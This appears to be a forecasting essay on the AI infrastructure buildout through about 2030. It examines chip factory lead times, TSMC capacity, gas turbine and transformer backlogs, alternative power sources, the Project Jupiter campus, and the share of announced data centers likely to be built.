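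They applied this to OpenAI, which they thought had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they expected lengthening lead times to delay this until around 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies devoted a larger share of their compute to them.

The five-year delay depends heavily on whether investors wait for results between rounds. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or about 1.8 tenfold steps, so it would add about 1.8 years to the lead time. The other three years of delay come from the pauses between rounds. If companies kept placing orders at the old pace without waiting for results, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2032, and growth would slow from 2.2-fold to about 1.8-fold a year.

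Edelman and Ho had doubts. Better benchmarks, for instance, might let investors judge a model's economic value before its release instead of waiting for it. Governments could pay to speed things up, companies could apply for permits before they had the money, and robots might eventually build faster. Edelman and Ho also thought the effect could be half as large, with each tenfold increase adding "4 months instead of 8 months". That doesn't quite match the year they gave earlier, so their estimate of the effect's size is rough, though they were much more confident about its direction.

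xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days and filled it with more than 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3. This is good evidence that a determined company can build a data center faster than usual. It is little evidence that fabs can be built faster, because xAI was buying chips that TSMC already had the capacity to make.

There has been little sign of a slowdown in the 15 months since the essay. Worldwide chip sales, measured in computing power, have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. This is a loose test, because the prediction was about a single company's compute and many of the projects it covers take two years or more. But investors don't seem to be pausing between rounds. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the largest cloud companies would have spent more if they could have got the chips.

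The essay was right that chip factories would become a constraint, and this happened sooner than its table suggests. TSMC was short of 3nm capacity by early 2026, probably well before any AI company had invested $300 billion in compute. Edelman and Ho had allowed for this in a note, pointing out that several companies would have to share TSMC's chips. So far, lead times seem to be limiting how fast supply can grow to meet demand, without making buyers more cautious. If that continues, the delay looks more likely to be closer to two years than to five.

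### Ceilings and floors for 2027 and 2028

Lead times most firmly limit fabs that start from bare land. Even at the fast end of Wei's range, a fab begun in December 2026 would produce its first chips in December 2028 and would still have to ramp up production. Such fabs, whether TSMC's or a newcomer's, will add practically nothing to supply in 2027 or 2028.

For 2027 as a whole, buildings that already exist or are nearly ready set the limit. TSMC reportedly plans to have capacity for 320,000 wafers a month by the middle of the year, with 110,000 at 2nm and 210,000 at 3nm. Conversions could raise those figures. Mizuho's increase for packaging was about a sixth, so a cautious ceiling for mid-2027 might allow a fifth more, or roughly 380,000.

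The total for 2028 is less certain, because equipment ordered in the first half of 2027 could still be making chips before the end of 2028. Forecasts are also still changing. Shilov reported in June that TSMC expected its capacity at 2nm and the closely related A16 process to grow 70% a year through 2028. In July, Wei told an analyst who asked about the 2nm figure that it was now bigger. ASML plans to make about 30% more lithography machines in 2027, according to the brokers' notes, which would ease another limit.

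The best floor for both years is the capacity TSMC should have at the end of 2026, reportedly 90,000 wafers a month at 2nm and 180,000 at 3nm. The company has paid for this capacity and has good reason to keep it, though it may move some of it from one process to another. Weak demand could still leave machines idle, but that looks unlikely in 2027, since in July Wei described the gap between demand and supply as "very big".

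The two 3nm fabs due in 2027 are nearly certain enough to count toward the floor. The Arizona building is finished, and TSMC is installing the tools and has said the fab is slightly ahead of schedule. But neither fab will be making many wafers by the end of 2027, so they raise the floor more for 2028 than for 2027.

TSMC will likely open its second Tainan fab and a fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028 as planned, but it could still postpone either one. The Kumamoto project has already switched once from a 7nm-class process to 3nm, so it was safer to predict that the fab would be built than to predict what it would make.

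TSMC's largest promise adds very little to what is already locked in. The company now says it will invest $265 billion in Arizona, but when analysts asked about the timing of the latest $100 billion, Wei said there was no firm schedule and that it would depend on the market and customers' demand. He also doubts the total demand that customers report. He said each one estimates its own needs honestly, but "all the truth together is not a truth".

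### If Taiwan's factories stopped

All these floors depend on factories in Taiwan continuing to run. TSMC makes its 2nm chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and it will not make 3nm chips abroad until its Arizona fab opens in the third quarter of 2027. Shilov counted 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, while the one in Arizona was still being planned. An earthquake, a blockade or a long power failure could therefore stop most of the world's production of new AI chips at once.

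Fuel is one weak point. During the disruption in the Middle East in April 2026, TSMC told investors that the Taiwanese government had secured enough liquefied natural gas to last "through at least May", only about six weeks ahead. The company had its own reserves of helium and other gases and expected no near-term disruption.

A shock of this kind cannot push chip supply above the ceiling, but it would remove the floor for new chips and lower the realistic maximum. Replacement fabs elsewhere would take two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, and their builders would be competing for the same equipment. Intel or the packaging firm Amkor could do some of the packaging, but the wafers would be much harder to replace.

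Chips already installed outside Taiwan would keep working, and if they last six years, nearly all would still be running after two years without deliveries. A forecast that has to hold even if a government blockades Taiwan can therefore include roughly the present stock of chips, plus whatever fabs elsewhere can make and somebody can package.

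## Electricity supply and the ways round a shortage

AI chips need electricity, and the equipment that supplies it also has long waiting lists. In July 2026, the American gas turbine manufacturer GE Vernova was taking reservations for machines it would deliver in 2031, as Martucci reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). Still, the turbine shortage limits AI less firmly than the shortage of chip factories does, because a data center can get its electricity in many ways, while nobody has a good replacement for a 3nm wafer.

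A bottleneck fixes an outcome only if there is no way around it. If data centers could run only on large gas turbines, turbine production would limit how many new data centers could be built. But they can also use the grid, fuel cells or small engines, so the limit is the total power that all these sources could supply by a given date. Two sources may depend on the same scarce input, such as a gas pipeline, in which case adding their separate capacities overstates the total.

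A substitute must also be affordable, and AI companies can pay a lot for one. A fully equipped 1 GW data center costs $8.5 billion a year, so each month it stands idle wastes roughly $700 million. A year's electricity for the same site also costs about $700 million at $80 per megawatt-hour, which is close to what American factories pay. Paying double for electricity for a year would therefore add about as much cost as a one-month delay in getting it.

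### How a data center gets power

A developer who wants grid power applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra load. The utility may then have to strengthen the lines and build a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use. Somebody also has to generate the power. Some of this work can overlap, so the slowest part usually determines when the site gets power.

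Waits for a grid connection vary greatly by location. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centers, warned that new large sites could wait up to seven years, though speculative requests lengthen such queues. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025, or about two and a half years.

Demand has grown since then. Data centers ordered more electrical equipment from GE Vernova in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Storrow, 2026, *Data centers order more power equipment than ever before*). By the end of September, its grid equipment division had $42.2 billion of unfilled equipment orders, 60% more than a year earlier (Phillips, 2026, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*). That equals about 2.7 years of the division's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, so waits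 for transformers have probably not shortened much.

Siemens Energy, GE Vernova's German rival, plans to make 50% more transformers by 2030, but much of that increase will come too late for data centers opening in 2028. GE Vernova has agreed to buy Trench, which makes high-voltage equipment, for $9 billion, but the purchase itself will not add any factories.

A developer can avoid much of this by building a power plant on site, but then needs generators, fuel and usually an air-pollution permit. Siemens Energy quotes a wait of three years or more for gas turbines, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*.

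### How many years of turbines are sold

GE Vernova (2026) reported 116 GW of gas turbines under contract at the end of June. It expected to reach an annual output of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. At 20 GW a year, producing the turbines under contract would take 5.8 years, but it will take less time if output grows as planned. The table assumes that output rises evenly between the company's targets and then stays at 30 GW.

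| Period | Output (GW) | Total since July 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 | 10 |
| 2027 | 22 | 32 |
| 2028 | 24 | 56 |
| 2029 | 27 | 83 |
| 2030 | 30 | 113 |
| 2031 | 30 | 143 |

On this schedule, the 116 GW would keep the factories busy until early 2031. Scott Strazik, the chief executive, said in July that 2031 was already more than half contracted, so either some earlier slots were still free or he expected slower deliveries than the table shows. By October the company expected to have at least 130 GW under contract at the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), which would fill the schedule until late 2031.

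GE Vernova may miss its targets. It shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 12 GW a year, although shipments can vary a lot between quarters. But it is mostly putting new machines into existing factories, which is quicker than building new factories. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that it had installed about 325 of the machines by the middle of the year and expected to have about 400 by the end. The 30 GW target is less certain. Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, thinks it depends on the company firming up future orders (Jaffe, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, 2026).

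Siemens Energy had 69 GW on order and expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW this year, so its backlog equals about four and a half years of output. But it told customers to expect a wait of about three years. It is adding capacity, and some customers probably order well before they need delivery, which leaves earlier slots for others. Dividing backlog by output can therefore overstate the wait for a new buyer.

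The third large manufacturer, Mitsubishi, had 35 GW of large turbines on order and planned to double its capacity, according to Penrod (2026) in *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*. Its chief financial officer, Hiroshi Nishio, said this did not mean Mitsubishi would immediately seek twice as many orders. Turbine makers have reason to be careful, because they had too much capacity for much of the past decade. Siemens Energy now thinks high demand could last through 2035, as Penrod reported in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (2026), but it sells turbines and has an interest in customers believing that.

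### Firm orders and reservations

Only 53 GW of GE Vernova's 116 GW were firm orders. The other 63 GW were slot reservations, in which a customer pays to hold a place in the production schedule and decides later whether to order. Customers converted 10 GW of reservations into orders during the second quarter.

A buyer who gives up a reservation would normally lose the payment. GE Vernova does not disclose the size of that payment in its results, so outsiders cannot calculate what it would cost to undo the commitment. Cancelling a firm order should cost more, because buyers typically pay in installments while the manufacturer builds the machine.

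If firm orders occupy the earliest slots, they fill GE Vernova's schedule until about November 2028. Most deliveries after that depend on customers who can still withdraw, but if one does, another will probably take the slot. Buyers are still signing even though GE Vernova expects the average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Turbine production in 2027 and 2028 is therefore close to locked in, since no single customer's withdrawal is likely to change it much, but where each turbine will go is still uncertain.

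A collapse in AI spending would be more serious because many customers might leave at once, but other buyers could take some of the turbines. Data center operators make up only about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas-equipment customers, although utilities also buy turbines to supply data centers. Christian Bruch, Siemens Energy's chief executive, said that heavy buying for American data centers had led many other customers to postpone decisions. Some of those customers would presumably come back if prices fell.

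### Other ways to get power

The simplest way around a shortage of turbines from the three large manufacturers is to buy from another company. Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). ServerNews reported that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbines ordered in the United States. These suppliers shorten the wait for turbines, but their customers still need gas and permits.

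Data centers can also run on many small generators. GE Vernova took orders for 61 turbines derived from aircraft engines in the second quarter, more than its 52 orders for large ones, though each produces far less power. Piston engines are even smaller. A large one produces perhaps 10 to 20 MW, so a gigawatt site would need 50 to 100 of them, plus spares. Small turbines and piston engines usually burn more gas per unit of electricity than a large modern plant, and neighbors and regulators may object to the pollution. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faces new litigation over gas turbines and a possible $6.1 million fine over a data center in Mississippi.

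Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they produce much less local air pollution. They cost very roughly $3,000 a kilowatt, or $3 billion a gigawatt, which is about a tenth of the price of the data center. In 2025 the main American supplier, Bloom Energy, said it could power an entire data center within 90 days. That may be realistic for a modest site, but Bloom planned to be able to make only 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026.

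Batteries can power a site with stored electricity during the few hours when the grid is short. Four hours of storage for a 1 GW site would cost around $800 million at $200 per kilowatt-hour. A site with batteries, or one that can pause some of its computing, may be able to connect before the utility has built enough capacity for the busiest hours of the year.

Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by using less at peak times. Idling 0.25% of a gigawatt data center's computing wastes about $21 million a year, far less than a one-month delay would cost. But the estimate covers only the supply of electricity, not the limits of the lines that carry it, so a particular site might still have to wait for a new line or transformer.

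Restarting closed nuclear plants would add much less. Owners have announced restarts at Palisades in Michigan, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together the three reactors would provide about 2.25 GW, less than a single data center campus in New Mexico is designed to use. The United States has few other closed reactors in good enough condition to restart.

### Project Jupiter

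The campus, called Project Jupiter, is near Santa Teresa, close to the borders with Texas and Mexico. STACK Infrastructure is developing it, Oracle will lease it, and OpenAI will use its computers. It is designed to draw 2.45 GW, enough for nearly a million AI chips, and could cost up to $165 billion, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026).

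The original design for Project Jupiter included its own power plant, with gas turbines and diesel generators. In June 2026 Oracle applied to use Bloom fuel cells instead (Lopez, *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions*, 2026). The stated reason was to reduce pollution, but the change also meant the project no longer needed large turbines. Oracle published more detailed plans at the start of July, which the state still had to approve (Zepeda, *Oracle releases new energy-specific proposals for "Project Jupiter" in Santa Teresa*, 2026).

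Fuel cells need gas too, and the gas was supposed to come through a new 17.77-mile pipeline. State regulators refused the pipeline twice. Its expected completion slipped from August 15, 2026, to February 1, 2027. ServerNews reported in July that the research firm SemiAnalysis thought the gas problems could delay the campus by a year or two, and that the backup plans also had problems.

By October, Project Jupiter had received a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events outside a company's control prevent it from meeting a contract. Oracle began considering trucking in gas, as Gentin reported in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (2026). It has supplied a site near Salt Lake City that way for more than a year, at about four times the price of pipeline gas.

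The extra cost of trucking gas might be acceptable. If pipeline gas costs $3 per million British thermal units (Btu) and the fuel cells need 7 million Btu to make a megawatt-hour, fuel for 1 GW costs about $184 million a year by pipeline and $736 million by truck. The extra $552 million is about 6.5% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt data center.

Trucking the gas is harder. At full power the campus would use about 410 billion Btu a day. If a large trailer of compressed gas holds around 400 million Btu, the campus would need about a thousand deliveries a day, or one every minute and a half. Trucks could perhaps supply the first building while it waits for the pipeline, but they are a poor way to run the whole campus.

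The plant also still had no air permit. On October 16, Oracle announced a redesign that would cut the plant's permitted emissions by about 35%, including more than 3 million tons of greenhouse gases a year (Oracle, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*). If greenhouse gases fall by the same 35%, the permit would still allow nearly 6 million tons a year. Three days later, crews were working on the campus but had not started on the power plant (Gentin 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*).

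Fuel cells were a good substitute for turbines, but they also need gas and an air permit, so Oracle's project was still waiting for a pipeline and a state agency's approval. Turbines and fuel cells are two versions of the same route to 2.45 GW at Santa Teresa, because regulators could block both by refusing the pipeline. The chips are less tied to the site, so if the campus opens late, Oracle and OpenAI can send them to any other building that has power.

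### What will be running in 2028 to 2030

Most of the electricity that AI uses in 2028 will come from power plants that already exist or are under construction. A large turbine ordered from Siemens Energy in December 2026, with a three-year wait, would arrive in December 2029, and the buyer would still have to install it. So almost every large gas plant that starts up before 2030 will use a turbine that somebody has already ordered or reserved. Developers can still add fuel cells, small engines and batteries for 2028, so the total for that year is not yet fixed.

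The new gas plants will probably run for decades. If the 53 GW of turbines on firm order from GE Vernova run a little over half the time and emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they will emit about 100 million tonnes a year. Over 37 years, the average life of retired gas units, that comes to nearly 4 gigatonnes, about 0.6% of the committed emissions that Tong and colleagues found worldwide. Only part of these emissions is due to AI, and some of the plants will replace dirtier coal. The emissions are also less certain than the turbines, because owners could run the plants less if cheaper power became available.

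Part of the increase in electricity bills is already locked in. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power plants in advance to be available at peak times. The auction price for most of its region was about $29 per megawatt-day for the year ending in May 2025. For the year ending in May 2028 it is $333, the highest the rules allowed, and PJM's independent monitor blames data centers for much of the increase. Unless the rules change, customers will pay that price even if no one starts another data center.

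It is harder to judge whether power will limit total AI computing. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and chips do 40% more computing per watt each year, the power they need will grow about 1.8-fold a year, from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 54 GW at the end of 2026 and 170 GW at the end of 2028. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy can together make perhaps 78 GW of turbines in 2027 and 2028, for all their customers, so gas turbines alone cannot support that growth.

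The world as a whole is adding much more electricity than this. It installed about 585 GW of renewable capacity in 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. That capacity might produce 100 GW on average. AI would need more than half that much new power each year to stay on trend through 2028, which is physically possible. But nearly two-thirds of the new capacity was in China, where American AI companies are unlikely to put their largest data centers.

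There is evidence that a lack of power has already held companies back. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his problem was having chips he could not plug in, because he lacked finished buildings close to power. But Chiam and colleagues found that by March 2026 the largest cloud companies wanted more chips than they could get. Since then, turbine buyers have accepted much higher prices instead of leaving the queue.

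Through 2027, power supply will probably affect where companies put their chips and which sites open late more than how many chips they run. From 2028, if chip supply stays on trend, power could limit the total number of chips running, most likely in the United States first. The warning sign would be chips piling up in warehouses across the industry while developers bid up the rent of any building with a working power connection.

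## How much of what is announced gets built

Developers have announced far more data centers than they will finish on time, and some that they will never start. Sightline Climate, a research firm, counted 190 GW of capacity in 777 large projects announced since the start of 2024. That is about six times the power all AI chips sold as of 2025 would need. How much of this capacity belongs in a forecast depends mostly on how far each project has progressed.

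### From announcement to operation

A data center announcement may be only a press release with a size, a place and an opening date. The developer then has to buy land, lease it or sign an option on it, agree on a power supply with a utility or a maker of generators, and get zoning approval and permits. Next it orders the equipment with the longest waits, such as transformers, and usually pays a deposit. Construction starts when crews clear the land. The data center is operating once it has power and its computers are working.

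Developers don't always follow this order. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the largest cloud companies now order transformers while still defining a project. They consider a project past its riskiest phase once the developer has at least two of three things: land, a definite power supply and permits.

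The completion rate for data center projects depends on the stage at which it is measured. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) followed about 1,700 American projects from as far back as 2003. Developers abandoned 33% of them before construction and very few after it began, so the completion rate was about two-thirds for projects in planning and close to 100% for those under construction.

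These rates may not hold for today's projects, which are much bigger. The average project in the sample was worth about $100 million, while the average plan from 2025 was worth almost $2 billion. Developers abandoned 30% of the projects worth more than $250 million, which is reassuring, but the sample contained only 169 projects that large.

The rate also depends on the deadline. Historically, about 72% of American data centers due to open within a year did so on time, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). For current projects, the bank expected about 60% over one year and 50% over two. Most late projects will presumably open eventually.

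Without a deadline, a young project is easily mistaken for a failed one, because preparation alone often takes years. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that 90% of the 583 projects companies announced in 2025 had not reached construction by June 2026. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts the time before construction at 3 years for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon and 5.7 years for everyone else. Construction then takes 2.3 years for those four and 2.7 for the others, so experience shortens the preparation far more than the construction.

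### The argument over 2026

In February 2026 Sightline Climate reported that at least 16 GW of capacity, in about 140 projects, was due to open worldwide that year. Only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, although construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline concluded that 30 to 50% of the capacity was unlikely to open before the end of the year, and noted that 26% of the capacity due in 2025 had run late.

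These figures don't fit together well. If 30 to 50% is delayed, 8 to 11 GW still opens. But only 5 GW was under construction, and a site where work had not begun by February could hardly open by December. Either Sightline expected some sites to be built extraordinarily fast, or more was under construction than it counted.

The prediction became more dramatic as it spread. Sightline had written about delays worldwide and knew of only nine cancellations, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. TechSpot then reported that 30 to 50% of the AI data centers planned for the United States would be "delayed or canceled". In July, a firm called Currence republished the same counts, according to Patrizio (2026), *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. The figure of 5 GW "currently under construction" was five months old by then.

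SynMax, which analyzes satellite images of construction sites, estimated that about 40% of the American projects due in 2026 would miss their dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. One was a 1.4 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of the year. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with building work on only one. SynMax thought a single building might open by December but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle both replied that construction was on schedule.

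Knuhtsen and colleagues answered in June that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, not counting the buildings they rent. They thought Sightline was tracking mainly large, well-publicized projects, many by inexperienced developers, and that such projects are the most likely to be delayed. For example, Energy Abundance had announced a 5 GW campus, Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images showed no work at the site. Anyone who had relied on the press release would now record a delay, but SemiAnalysis had never expected the 300 MW to open on schedule.

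SemiAnalysis's forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months, and its forecast for leased data centers had changed by less than 5%. This stability is limited evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because they could have been wrong from the start.

Sightline uses software to collect announcements, permits and other signals, and its analysts rate how ready each project is. It sells the results to utilities, energy companies and investors. SynMax takes expected opening dates from its partner IIR Energy and compares them with weekly satellite images, looking for cleared land, first structures and finished buildings. Its subscribers include investors who want to learn of delays before they affect a company's reported earnings. SemiAnalysis reads local filings, orders its own satellite images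 and visits sites. It sells its forecasts to technology companies, equipment makers and investors. All three firms gain if customers distrust free information, and SynMax gains in particular if customers worry about delays.

### What had opened

Nobody can count the whole of 2026 until the year is over, but SynMax has published a useful test that runs to the end of June. In September 2025 IIR Energy listed 168 American projects, with a total capacity of 11 GW, that were due to open by then. According to SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, only 5.5 GW of this opened on time. Yet about 10 GW opened in all, because another 5.3 GW came from projects that were not on the September list. (The two parts add up to slightly more than the total, so the figures are rough.)

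The median project takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*, so most of those unlisted projects must already have been under construction in September 2025.

Sightline and SynMax were therefore more accurate about schedules. Half of the listed capacity was late, which is at the top of Sightline's range. SemiAnalysis was more accurate about how much capacity would open in total, because unlisted projects made up for nearly all of the delays.

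SemiAnalysis was also right that Sightline's count leaves out a lot. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW opened worldwide in 2025, but Goldman Sachs counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone. According to S&P Global (2026), power supplied to American data centers, including those that mine cryptocurrency, rose 25% that year to about 64.4 GW, which implies an increase of roughly 13 GW. These totals measure different things, so comparing one firm's forecast with another's result could easily show a shortfall or surplus that doesn't exist.

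By mid-August, only 10% of the US data center capacity due in 2026 showed no activity on the ground, according to SynMax's *Placing the Bust*. In February, Sightline had put more than two-thirds of the world's 2026 capacity at the announced stage. The figures differ partly because SynMax's covers the United States and Sightline's covers the world, and sites that had only been cleared by August will not be finished data centers by December. Still, SynMax's figure makes it hard to believe that most of the year's capacity was only planned.

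SemiAnalysis's forecast of 21 GW of American additions in 2026, as reported in SynMax's article, may still be too high. Goldman Sachs counted 2.2 GW in the first quarter and expected 11.5 GW over the rest of the year, for a total of 13.7 GW. If the 10 GW in SynMax's test all opened after early September 2025, the pace was about 12 GW a year. Unless SemiAnalysis counts capacity much more generously, openings would have had to speed up sharply in the second half of 2026 to reach 21 GW.

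A project can also miss its deadline and still be built quickly. The developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of 2025, but about 25 MW was running in mid-December. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW building took 10 or 11 months instead of the promised four, which they still consider very fast for the industry.

### What satellites can show

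Epoch AI also tracks individual sites and publishes its data for free. It combines high-resolution satellite images with permits and public documents (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*, 2026). An analyst can see in the images whether a building has a roof, cooling units and generators, and whether there is a substation next to it, but it is much harder to see whether the chips are installed.

In June 2026, the first building at CoreWeave's Helios site in Afton, Texas, looked complete from the outside. Epoch AI still credited it with no computing power, because construction was continuing around it and CoreWeave probably needed time to install its chips. SynMax flies drones with thermal cameras over some sites to check whether computers are running, since running computers give off heat.

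In April 2026, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was working at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, less than Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI moved its date for reaching 600 MW from April 1 to late May, and its date for the last two buildings from July to November (*Changelog*, 2026). A prediction of Abilene's capacity in a particular spring month could therefore have been badly wrong, though one for the end of the year needed only a small correction.

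On November 18, Epoch AI's database contained 96 large AI sites, 76 of them operating and 20 under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). Those numbers can't be used to calculate a completion rate, because projects that are abandoned before construction never enter the database.

### Connection queues

The largest numbers in this debate come from requests to connect to the grid. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, and data centers accounted for over 87% of them. Texas's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues put such requests nationwide at more than 1,000 GW, up from over 500 GW in December 2025.

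Requesting a grid connection costs very little compared with building a data center, so developers often apply in several regions and go ahead only at the best site. One real project can then appear in the queues several times. Texas's Senate Bill 6 now requires applicants to show that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, and speculative applications have slowed since. But $100,000 is only 1/300,000 of the cost of a $30 billion data center. Suppliers of on-site power commonly ask for 10 to 15% in advance, or $300 million to $450 million on $3 billion worth of fuel cells. An equipment order is therefore much better evidence of a serious project than a place in the queue.

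SemiAnalysis classifies 311 GW of the Texas requests as "phantom" data centers. If data centers account for about 357 GW of the queue, roughly 46 GW remains. Running all of that at once would still increase the state's peak demand by half.

The record is longer for power plants seeking grid connections. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only about 14% of the capacity that applicants asked to connect to American grids between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023. The rate was about 19% by number of projects, so larger plants were less likely to succeed. In 2025, applicants withdrew more than 750 GW of power plants from the queues and added 600 GW of new requests, according to S&P Global's report on the laboratory's recent data.

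If the 14% applied to Texas, 410 GW of requests would become about 57 GW of working sites. That estimate is uncertain because many of those power plants were wind and solar farms, whose costs and customers differ from those of data centers, and because data centers have not been applying in such numbers for long enough to have a record of their own. The laboratory's figures mainly show that it is normal for most of the capacity in a queue never to be built.

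### Local opposition

Opponents of data centers have had the most success before construction. In December 2025, for instance, developers withdrew a rezoning request for a $1 billion project in Michigan after months of protest over water, electricity and secrecy, according to Latitude Media. The township then declared a six-month moratorium on new proposals. Without the rezoning, the developers had no right to build there, and they had little to lose by leaving.

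Withdrawing a proposal does not always end the project. Knuhtsen and colleagues say developers increasingly pull out before a formal vote, so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a public rejection, and then try a friendlier county or submit a different design. The developer abandons the original site, but a similar data center may open elsewhere a year or two later.

Opponents rarely stop a well-funded project that already has its land and customers, but they can delay it for a long time through permits, hearings and rights of way. For example, SemiAnalysis no longer expects Project Jupiter in New Mexico to get power before 2029.

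Data center moratoriums have spread quickly. In April Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and SemiAnalysis dismissed the movement as irrelevant to 2026, partly because Maine had less than 5 MW planned. In July New York imposed a one-year statewide moratorium, and 127 other American jurisdictions had similar bans, according to *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *CBRE* that by late August the property firm CBRE was treating local approval as a constraint alongside power and fiber-optic connections.

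SemiAnalysis was probably right about 2026, because a ban on new construction doesn't affect a building that is almost finished. But if New York's order keeps a developer from clearing land until July 2027, a data center built at the median pace will open around January 2029. Developers can go elsewhere if only a few states do this, but if many do, developers will compete for the same friendly counties and grid connections, and the national total for 2029 could fall.

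It is hard to measure how many projects opponents have stopped. The monitoring group Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opposition "blocked or delayed" in the first quarter of 2026, and at least $156 billion worth in all of 2025, according to S&P Global. Both totals combine cancelled projects with delayed ones.

Counts of announced cancellations have the opposite weakness, because many developers probably let a project lapse without telling anyone. The nine cancellations Sightline counted are about 1% of the projects it tracks. Brandsaas and colleagues found a far higher abandonment rate, 33%, counting a project as abandoned if it had spent four years in planning without starting.

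### Turning a pipeline into a forecast

The pipeline is all the projects that have been announced but are not yet operating. As with chip orders, a forecaster can estimate how much of it will be built by multiplying the capacity at each stage by that stage's expected completion rate and adding up the results. Past completion rates provide some guidance on what to expect.

| Starting point | Outcome | Rate | Source |
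|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant applies to join a US grid, 2000–2018 | Operating by end of 2023 | 14% of capacity | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory |
| US data center in planning | Construction begins | 67% of projects | Brandsaas and colleagues |
| US data center listed in September 2025 as due by June 2026 | Opens on time | 50% of capacity | SynMax |
| US data center due within four quarters | Opens on time | 72% | Goldman Sachs |
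| US data center under construction | Eventually finished | Close to 100% | Brandsaas and colleagues |

Good figures for the stages in between are scarce, so the next table uses an assumed pipeline and assumed weights, both chosen to be roughly consistent with these rates. It shows how much of the pipeline, set at 90 GW in December 2026, would be operating by the end of 2028.

| Stage in December 2026 | Capacity (GW) | Low weight | Central weight | High weight | Central result (GW) |
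|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 40 | 0% | 5% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Site secured | 20 | 5% | 15% | 25% | 3.0 |
| Power agreed | 10 | 25% | 40% | 55% | 4.0 |
| Equipment ordered | 8 | 50% | 65% | 80% | 5.2 |
| Under construction | 12 | 80% | 90% | 95% | 10.8 |
| Total | 90 | 17.1 GW | 25.0 GW | 32.3 GW | 25.0 |

The capacity expected to be built is 25 GW, or 28% of the pipeline, with a range of about 17 to 32 GW. Projects under construction make up 13% of the pipeline's capacity but 43% of the capacity expected to be built. A cautious minimum would include little beyond these projects, for a total of about 10 GW.

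The range allows for weights that are all too high or all too low, as they might be if a recession or a shortage of electricians affected every site. Luck with individual projects adds more uncertainty, especially when the projects are large. Suppose the central weights are exactly right and each project succeeds or fails independently. The total then has about a 90% chance of falling between 21 and 29 GW if every project is 500 MW, or between 18 and 32 GW if every project is 2 GW.

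Brandsaas and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of American data center investment using plans from September 2025. On average, simulated investment reached an annual rate of about $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026, but the middle 90% of results ranged from about $240 billion to $450 billion. Most of the spread came from whether developers abandoned a few very large projects.

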